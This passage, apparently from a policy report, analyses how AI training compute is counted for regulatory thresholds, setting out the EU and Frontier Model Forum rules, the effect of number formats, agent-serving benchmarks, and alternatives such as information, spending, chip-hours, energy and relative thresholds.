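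The 30 percent margin is narrow compared with what outsiders can achieve, since even Epoch AI's most confident estimates may be off by a factor of three. But it still leaves some cases undecided. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which includes values on both sides of the 10²⁵ threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵.

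### A run just below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model for 8 million H100 hours and measures utilization of 35 percent against the chip's dense BF16 peak:

8 × 10⁶ × 3,600 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 = 9.97 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run is 0.3 percent below the threshold. At 36 percent utilization it would be above it. The choice of peak speed has a much larger effect:

| Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | Utilization | Result, FLOP |
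|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense: 989 | 35% | 9.97 × 10²⁴ |
| FP8, dense: 1,979 | 35% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| FP8, dense: 1,979 | 17.5% | 9.97 × 10²⁴ |

The second row is wrong because it combines an FP8 peak with a utilization measured against BF16. This doubles the estimate, so the error is 50 percent of the reported figure, far outside the margin. Using the H100's sparse BF16 peak, also 1,979 trillion, would cause the same error. The Commission's formula uses "peak theoretical performance" without specifying a number format, although its example uses 989 trillion for the H100.

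The formula also includes "GPU utilisation" without defining it, so a provider could mistakenly use hardware FLOP utilization or the figure from monitoring tools. Using hardware FLOP utilization for a run with full recomputation would make the estimate a third too high. The error would be a quarter of the reported figure, just within the margin.

The architecture-based method avoids these problems because it requires no peak speed or number format. The same run could have trained a dense model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the approximation. But if the texts are 8,192 tokens long and the network's width is also 8,192, attention adds an eighth, raising the total to 1.11 × 10²⁵. Counting only each token's comparisons with earlier tokens still gives 1.05 × 10²⁵. A provider near the threshold should therefore count the operations in every layer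 rather than use the approximation.

### The Frontier Model Forum's principles

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published its own recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* agrees with the Commission on equal counting and on leaving out recomputed activations. It explicitly includes integer operations. The two documents differ on several other points:

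| Question | Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded work | Counts discarded samples of private synthetic data, but not exploratory research | Does not count discarded versions or branches of a model |
| Tolerance | 30 percent of the reported estimate | Approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent |
| Hardware method | Chips × time × peak speed × utilization | Chip-days × peak speed |

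The two documents differ less on discarded work than they appear to. Neither would count the compute for the copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra that NVIDIA switched to BF16, because NVIDIA used those copies only to measure the loss gap. The documents differ when a developer generates data and throws most of it away, a case the Forum's brief doesn't discuss.

The difference in tolerance matters more for the borderline run, where leaving out attention would change the total by more than 5 percent. The Commission's rule would allow that omission, but the Forum's would not.

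For that run, the Forum's hardware method gives 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost three times the actual figure, because it has no term for utilization. This overestimate is acceptable for a first check, which the brief suggests as one use. If the result is below the threshold, the actual total is too, as long as the calculation uses the peak speed of the shortest format in the run. Using the BF16 peak could underestimate the compute of a run that used FP8 efficiently.

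The Forum also recommends that developers report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months. This would address Heim and Koessler's concern about recalculating and reporting every modified version.

### Cheaper operations

Equal counting has practical advantages. A developer can calculate the total before choosing a number format, and does not have to recalculate it if the format changes during training. Switching to a shorter format can't bring a run under the threshold. Regulators also don't have to choose a weight for each new format or defend it to companies that would prefer a different weight.

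However, each faster format makes the same number of operations cheaper. The table shows how many chip-hours it takes to reach 10²⁵ FLOP if every chip runs at 30 percent of its dense peak:

| Chip and format | Chip-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 29.7 million |
| H100, BF16 | 9.4 million |
| H100, FP8 | 4.7 million |
| Rubin, BF16 | 2.3 million |
| Rubin, 84 percent NVFP4 and 16 percent BF16 | 0.6 million |

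Chip-hours fall by a factor of 50 from the first row to the last. Most of this comes from faster chips, which would have made the threshold easier to reach even in BF16. The change of format on Rubin contributes a factor of 3.9, or about one year's growth in the compute of the largest models at the usual estimate of fourfold per year. The real reduction from the format change is probably smaller, since chips tend to reach a lower share of their peak in shorter formats.

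Prices from 2024, now out of date, illustrate the effect in dollars. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calculated that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $69 million on H100s, assuming FP8, 40 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour. For the older A100, he calculated $119 million, assuming BF16, 60 percent utilization and $0.80 per chip-hour. He suggested adding 50 percent for bugs and other problems, and predicted that the EU's lower threshold would cover more companies than regulators expected.

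With the same assumptions but the BF16 peak, the H100 run would cost $140 million. SB 1047, with its $100 million condition, would then have covered the BF16 run but not the FP8 run, although both perform 10²⁶ operations on the same type of chip. Clark's FP8 figure was optimistic, because at the speed DeepSeek's H800s sustained in its FP8 run, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 81 million chip-hours and cost $161 million. Whether a run meets a cost condition therefore depends on utilization as well as format.

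A fast format also makes it easier for a company that modifies another developer's model to become its legal provider. According to the Commission's FAQ, the company normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original developer trained in BF16 and the second company uses NVFP4 on the same number of Rubin chips, the second company could reach a third of the operations in about 4 percent of the original training time, assuming both run at the same share of peak.

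### Full credit for weaker operations

The Frontier Model Forum justifies counting operations equally across number formats by describing the total number of operations as the primary driver of capabilities. The loss-matched exchange rates support this for FP8, where an operation is worth at least 0.93 BF16 operations. The rates are lower for the best recent NVFP4 recipe, around 0.7 to 0.8, so a 4-bit run of 10²⁵ FLOP may produce a model only as good as one from a BF16 run of 7 or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

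This error is small for a threshold. It is about the size of the Commission's margin, and training compute grows by as much in roughly three months. It makes the law slightly too broad, but a provider in the EU can contest its classification. Older or cruder 4-bit recipes have lower exchange rates, but developers have little reason to use them in a run of this size.

### Distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

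How a developer divides its compute among training methods can distort the total much more than the number format does. Epoch AI argues against simply adding up the compute used for each method in a post written with contributors to Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter. The post does not discuss number formats, but its examples can be compared with the exchange rates above.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission's rules would leave out the teacher's training. For a student like DistilBERT, the count would exclude over 30 times as much compute as it included, whereas counting NVFP4 as BF16 overstates the useful training by less than half. But including the teacher's training would count the same operations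 again for each student, and one teacher can train many.

Generating synthetic data can also take a large share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating text for Microsoft's phi-4 used about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining, and calls this an extreme case. The EU counts this compute if the data is private, but the US order did not. Developers also use models to filter data and to build the tasks on which other models train, and it is less clear how much of that compute belongs in the total.

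Reinforcement learning can bring large gains with few extra operations. According to Epoch AI, training OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10 percent more compute than training GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. At its high setting, o1 solved 77 percent of the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Spending the same extra compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, and training-compute thresholds don't count those operations.

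Reinforcement learning has also become large enough to affect the total. For Reflection AI's Beam model, it took more than twice the chip time of pretraining. At the 4 to 5 percent of peak estimated earlier, it would have used 2.3 to 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in addition to about 3.6 × 10²⁴ for pretraining. Counting only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended, could miss over a third of Beam's training compute.

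Epoch AI's post still suggests that governments use compute thresholds to decide which models deserve scrutiny, together with tests of what the models can do. Developers allocate compute before training, and auditors can examine it afterwards. Heim and Koessler similarly view a threshold as a first filter.

### Who can check the total

For now, developers supply the training-compute figure themselves. A notification to the Commission must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Providers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission can now demand access to models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In California, developers must publish a report for each new frontier model,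 but the report does not have to include training compute.

Heim and Koessler proposed that cloud companies could verify compute, because they can see how much their customers use without access to the model or its data. But their billing records list chip-hours, and they need the number format and utilization to convert these to operations. For Beam's reinforcement learning, assuming 40 percent of the BF16 peak would give 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold, although that stage probably stayed well below it. Cloud companies also can't do this check when a developer owns its data centers.

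The on-chip counters that Pedersen and colleagues use at NVIDIA could narrow the uncertainty. But an inspector would have to subtract the operations used to recompute activations, which the Commission excludes from the total it asks for, and separate training from the evaluations and research that ran on the same chips.

A better check would compare a count based on the model with an estimate based on chip-hours. The developer would disclose the model's active parameters and number of tokens, and the cloud company would confirm the chip-hours. These figures are all public for DeepSeek-V3, and the chip-hour estimate, assuming 40 percent of the BF16 peak, is only 15 percent above the count based on the model. If the two results differed by a factor of two or more, the regulator would know to ask about the number format, the utilization or missing computation.

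California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

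## Alternatives to counting operations

California's review criteria would also be a fair test of any replacement for operation counts. A forecaster would add that figures from different years should stay comparable. Several proposed replacements measure finished work, such as the number of AI agents a chip can serve. Others measure information, or the chips, time and electricity a developer has to pay for.

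### The Inference Performance Index

How fast a chip runs a finished model depends on its memory and its links to other chips, and peak specifications reflect neither. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index for Epoch AI that accounts for both as well as operations per second. It compares chips on agent workloads, in which a model works through a long task in many steps and uses tools.

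Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes an index that expresses a chip's modeled capacity as a multiple of the GB300's. The GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but roughly 25 times its modeled capacity for running agents. Links between chips explain part of the difference. GB300s linked in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although both are Blackwell Ultra chips.

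A hypothetical example shows how memory and links reinforce each other. While an agent works, the chips store values that the attention step needs for earlier tokens, to avoid recalculating them. Suppose the model takes up 600 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves 5 gigabytes per chip for these values. A group of 72 GB300s, with 288 gigabytes each, has about 280 gigabytes per chip left over. Each GB300 therefore has about 56 times as much room for agents' work as each H100, although it has only 3.6 times the memory.

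Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales. Capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A change in the mix of chips is enough to produce such a gap. Suppose the world has 100 H100s and 25 GB300s, and buyers add 104 GB300s:

| | 8-bit speed, in H100s | Agent capacity, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 162.5 | 725 |
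| After | 422.5 | 3,325 |
| Growth | 2.6× | 4.6× |

The real stock contains many other chips, but the example shows why the 4.6-fold rate may not last. If buyers kept adding only GB300s, the two growth rates would converge. Extending the 4.6-fold rate for five years assumes that each new generation brings a similar jump.

The index is better than H100-equivalents for forecasting how many agents the world's chips can run, but it is less suitable for other purposes. The GB300's 25-fold lead is weak evidence of how it compares in training, and a legislator who used the index would have to write a particular model, response time and set of software assumptions into law. The index would also need new values if developers found a way for models to store much less about earlier tokens, even if the chips stayed the same.

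### Benchmarks for serving agents

Testers can also measure capacity on working machines, but they have to fix the response time, because a system that serves more users at once serves each of them more slowly. Nexithon Technologies cites a result from the organizers of MLPerf for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32 per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. Both totals are correct for the same system, although the first is 61 times the second.

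SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark called InferenceX, which repeats its tests whenever the software or hardware changes. Its older tests send single requests of fixed length. In August 2026 it added AgentX, which replays 393 recorded coding sessions, as Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, explain. SemiAnalysis replaces the original text with synthetic text but keeps the length of each request, the pauses, the helper agents and the amount of context that successive requests share. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists several rules that keep results comparable:

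- The tester keeps a fixed number of sessions running for at least 15 minutes.
- The model has to generate as many tokens as the recorded answer contained, so a system can't gain by stopping early.
- Each session starts with a unique marker, which prevents the system from reusing work from a different session.
- The scripts and logs are public.

AgentX accepts FP4, FP8, BF16 and INT4. It counts tokens, so SemiAnalysis doesn't need to decide how much an operation in each format is worth. SemiAnalysis also checks the accuracy of every configuration, which prevents a maker from gaining speed with a format that makes the answers inaccurate.

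Artificial Analysis, the testing company, has a similar benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, which finds the largest number of agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the middle of three service levels requires at least 60 tokens per second on three quarters of requests and a first token within five seconds on 95 percent of them. The software doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows down the maximum. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) divides that maximum by the chips' measured power to get its main result, agents per megawatt.

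Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200. Per chip, the figures are 57.5 and 1.4. The GB300 therefore supports 24 times as many agents per megawatt and 41 times as many per chip. The per-chip ratio is larger because each GB300 draws more electricity. Artificial Analysis counts only the power of the chips and their memory. Including CPUs, networks and cooling would lower both per-megawatt figures, probably by different proportions.

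TEAS, a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, maps the cost, accuracy and performance of each configuration instead of producing a main score. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) explains that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same". The benchmark includes the time an agent spends waiting for tools that run on the CPU, and covers unusual chips from Cerebras and Tenstorrent as well as GPUs. The team plans to add measured energy use.

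| Benchmark | Main result | Defense against tuning for the test |
|---|---|---|
| AgentX | Tokens per second per chip, dollar or megawatt at a given speed per user | Locked settings, public scripts and logs |
| AA-AgentPerf | Agents per megawatt at a given service level | Private test set |
| TEAS | Map of cost, accuracy and performance | Results that others can reproduce |

These results measure a combination of chip, software and model. On AgentX, NVIDIA reports that the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's performance per megawatt with one model and up to 80 times with another. Software alone can also change the ranking. AMD's MI355X matched NVIDIA's B200 in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro until August 21, when an update to vLLM put the B200 ahead. In doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), tuned software triples vLLM's peak output on the same B200 chips and beats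 all comparable published results for the newer GB300.

Which chip performs better can also depend on the measure. According to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026), Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the GB300 returned its first token sooner.

Uneven tuning across chip generations is a less obvious problem for forecasters. Measuring a trend requires testing several generations on the same model, and InferenceX still includes the A100 and H100. But engineers put most of their effort into new hardware. Quilici and colleagues attribute the H100 generation's poor results on Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, partly to a lack of tuning. Some of the measured progress between generations therefore comes from the older chips being less well tuned.

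In export control, the incentive to tune is reversed, because a chip maker that wants a license would prefer a low score. It could hold back its best software until after the test. A regulator could still use these benchmarks to check whether a formula based on specifications leaves out a feature that makes a large difference between chips, such as the H20's fast memory.

None of the benchmarks measures how capable the agents are. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* distinguishes whether a system can serve agents from whether the agents complete their tasks correctly. Unless the tester runs the same model on both chips, a chip that serves a thousand agents running a weak model scores higher than one that serves a hundred running a strong model.

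### Measuring information

Hawkins and Vuduc propose replacing operations with bits of information. In *Back to Bits*, an operation is worth the amount of uncertainty about its output that disappears once the inputs are known. They take the measure of uncertainty, entropy, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication:

entropy = sum over all possible values of p × log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability of each value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a value that never changes has 0. An ordinary digital operation always gives the same output for the same inputs, so knowing the inputs removes all uncertainty about the output, and the operation counts as the full entropy of its output.

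Suppose a chip multiplies two whole numbers from 0 to 3, and all 16 pairs are equally likely. Seven pairs give 0. The products 1, 4 and 9 come from one pair each, and 2, 3 and 6 from two pairs each. The multiplication is worth:

7/16 × log₂(16/7) + 3 × (1/16 × 4) + 3 × (2/16 × 3) = 2.40 bits

The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Operation on two numbers from 0 to 3 | Information |
|---|---|
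| Multiplication, all values equally likely | 2.40 bits |
| Addition, all values equally likely | 2.66 bits |
| Multiplication, each number is 0 three quarters of the time | 0.49 bits |
| Multiplication, one number is always 0 | 0 bits |

The multiplier performs the same operation in the first and third rows, but its output counts for only a fifth as much in the third because it is nearly always 0 and therefore easy to predict. The last row corresponds to structured sparsity. If a parameter is known in advance to be zero, multiplying by it produces no information, so a chipmaker gets no credit for skipping the operation. The second row is less appealing because an addition counts for more than a multiplication, even though addition needs a smaller circuit.

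A chip's rating can't depend on each customer's data, so Hawkins and Vuduc use the highest value that any distribution of inputs could produce. For this multiplication, the maximum is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, which requires all seven products to be equally likely. The maximum is harder to find for real chips, so Hawkins and Vuduc approximate it by multiplying the operations per second by the total number of input bits or output bits, whichever is smaller. In the example, this approximation gives 4 bits per multiplication, well above the true maximum.

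The approximation is practical, but it produces almost the same weights as TPP, so it also undervalues 4-bit operations in training. The full theory adds only small corrections for some formats. For example, FP16 has duplicate codes for "not a number" and uses 97.85 percent of its possible entropy, while the E5M2 version of FP8 uses 99.24 percent.

Another difficulty is deciding where one operation ends and the next begins. Under the approximation, multiplying two BF16 numbers into a 32-bit result counts as 32 bits. Multiplying 4,096 pairs and adding up the products therefore counts as over 131,000 bits if the analyst counts each multiplication, but at most 32 bits if the analyst counts only the final sum. Hawkins and Vuduc add up the capacities of independent parallel units, but the steps of one matrix multiplication aren't independent.

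The proposal is most useful as a way to think about unfamiliar hardware. It explains why a rule should ignore skipped zeros. It could in principle also cover chips whose results contain random errors, though the paper leaves most of that extension to future work. For a law or a forecast, it currently offers little that bit weighting doesn't.

### A separate model for each type of chip

Some of these difficulties come from trying to rank different chips on one scale. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), how much arithmetic agent workloads need relative to memory speed and size varies substantially with the task and the model. The paper therefore predicts that hardware will become more specialized, and cites NVIDIA's Rubin CPX as an early example.

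The H20 generates text slightly faster than the H100 for a few users, but the H100 is several times as fast with hundreds of users. Any single score therefore depends on an assumed mix of the two situations. If a maker doubles a chip's arithmetic speed, an index based on operations doubles, but tasks limited by memory run no faster.

The alternative is to model each type of chip separately, with its own limits and growth rates. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) describes such a model, which combines limits on arithmetic, memory speed, network speed and network delay. It searches for the best way to divide a language model among chips and the best number of requests to process together, and produces a curve of the fastest possible text generation at each cost per token. An analyst could calculate one curve for GPUs in groups of eight, another for groups of 72, and others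 for chips with a different design.

This approach works well for forecasting particular services, because memory and arithmetic can grow at different rates. It also needs many more inputs than a trend line, and each has its own error. Estimating the total capacity of a country or company still requires assuming a mix of workloads before adding up the chips, so the result is again a single number with the same hidden weights.

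Separate models are harder to use in law, where an exporter needs a yes-or-no answer. A regulator can get part of the benefit by setting several simple limits, as BIS did in January 2026 when it combined TPP with memory bandwidth. Adding limits means fewer chips can escape the rule by scoring low on one measure, but it also gives companies more numbers to dispute.

### Money, chip-hours and energy

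Another option is to measure a project's inputs, using its bills, usage logs or electricity meter readings. This avoids having to decide how much an operation in each number format should count. But the same amount of any input yields more operations every year.

The size of this effect follows from the trends in leading AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues found that their 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold per year while the number of chips grew 1.6-fold. Power and hardware cost both doubled each year, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study. Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in each input gives:

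| Fixed amount of | Growth in 16-bit speed per year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.6× | about 10× |
| Hardware spending | 1.25× | 3× |
| Power | 1.25× | 3× |

Shorter formats add further gains. Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar series, which measures each chip in its best format, grows 49 percent a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about seven times as much performance after five years.

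Money is the easiest of the three for the public to understand, but price changes affect it most. If a shortage raises the rent for a chip from $2 to $3 an hour, a training run that cost $80 million now costs $120 million and crosses a $100 million threshold without any change in the model. A developer that owns its chips can also choose how to spread their cost over several years and projects. Even cost per token depends on more than a chip's design. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) attributes Trainium3's low cost of use partly to its design and partly to Amazon's low-cost supply chain.

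Spending is useful for forecasts because companies report it and investors watch it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold per year. If performance per dollar improves by 25 to 49 percent per year, the number of operations that spending buys grows five- to sixfold per year. But the total doesn't show how much goes into training.

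Chip-hours are easier to verify than operations, because cloud companies already record them for billing, but they are a poor basis for comparing compute across years. At the same share of peak speed, a chip-hour on Rubin with a mixture of NVFP4 and BF16 yields 50 times as many operations as one on an A100 in BF16. The output of a chip-hour can also change from one quarter to the next. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total compute of those shipments doubled. Compute per chip therefore rose by about a fifth. A rule based on chip-hours also has to define a chip, because a Blackwell package contains two large pieces of silicon that work as one GPU.

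Energy changes less from one chip to the next, because faster chips usually draw more power. At 30 percent of peak speed and full power (400 watts for an A100 and 700 for an H100), 10²⁵ FLOP takes:

| Chip and format | Chip-hours | Energy for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 29.7 million | 11.9 GWh |
| H100, BF16 | 9.4 million | 6.6 GWh |
| H100, FP8 | 4.7 million | 3.3 GWh |

From the first row to the second, chip-hours fall by a factor of 3.2 and energy by a factor of 1.8. The switch to FP8 halves both. OpenAI's totals show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI, its data-center power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold per year.

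Power is also the hardest input to hide. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s, and capital costs of $35 billion. The owner of a site like this has to plan its grid connection or power plants years ahead. This makes power useful for forecasting total capacity and for deciding which sites to inspect. Power data can't show whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, because the meter combines training, failed runs and serving customers, and a developer can divide one training run among several sites.

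### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A law that uses any of the measures so far needs a fixed limit to determine which models it covers, and that limit covers more models each year as training gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A law could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. They forecast that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models per year from 2025 to 2028.

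The largest known run in Epoch AI's estimates is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If the largest run keeps growing at that pace, the threshold would pass California's 10²⁶ FLOP within six months and reach 2.5 × 10²⁶ after a year.

A relative threshold still counts operations, but it is less sensitive to how they are counted. If every estimate is double the true value, the same models remain within a factor of ten of the largest. The errors cancel less well when developers use different number formats. Suppose the largest run used NVFP4 and each of its operations was worth 0.7 BF16 operations. Counting operations in both formats equally would make the threshold for a BF16 model about 1.4 times too high.

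The main practical weakness is that everyone's obligations depend on one company's run, which that company may keep secret. If an outside estimate of that run is wrong by a factor of three, the threshold will be too. A company could also raise the threshold on purpose by wasting operations on a very large run. Developers also need to know before training whether the law will cover them. A regulator could solve part of this by publishing a fixed figure once a year, based on confidential reports from developers.

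Whether the threshold should rise depends on the purpose of the law. If regulators mainly worry about abilities that no earlier model had, a threshold that rises with the frontier directs their attention to the right developers. If they worry about a specific danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, a dangerous model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is no safer after someone else trains one with ten times as much. Better training methods may also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold.

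### The candidates compared

The table rates each measure as a guide to AI compute. A measure is stable across formats if it stays nearly the same when a developer switches to a shorter format and trains an equally good model. A measure of serving capacity also counts as stable if switching formats raises it only by as much as the switch raises capacity in practice.

| Measure | Stability across formats | Resistance to manipulation | Ease of checking | Data needed | Link to capability |
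|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, counted equally | Good | Fair; the rules for synthetic data leave gaps | Fair | Active parameters and tokens, or chip-hours, peak speed and utilization | Fair |
| Operations, weighted by bits | Poor for training runs, fair for chips | Fair; makers can slow one format | Good for chips, poor for training runs | Data sheet, or a record of formats used in training | Fair |
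| Inference Performance Index | Fair | Fair | Poor | Chip specifications and a model of the workload | Number of agents only |
| AgentX, AA-AgentPerf and TEAS | Good | Fair; makers can tune software or hold it back | Fair | Working chips, software and a test model | Number of agents only |
| Information, exact | Varies with the data | Unknown | Poor | Probabilities of all inputs | Unknown |
| Information, approximate | Same as bit weighting | Same as bit weighting | Good for chips | Bit lengths and operations per second | Fair |
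| Separate model for each type of chip | Good | Fair | Poor | Detailed specifications and workloads | Good for serving speed, otherwise weak |
| Money | Poor | Poor | Fair | Accounts and prices | Weak |
| Chip-hours | Poor | Fair | Good on rented chips | Usage logs and chip type | Weak |
| Energy | Poor | Good for whole sites | Good for sites, poor for single runs | Meter readings | Weak |
| Compute relative to the largest run | Good if developers use similar formats | Fair; one run can move the limit | Poor | Compute of the model and of the largest run | Fair; tracks rank, not ability |
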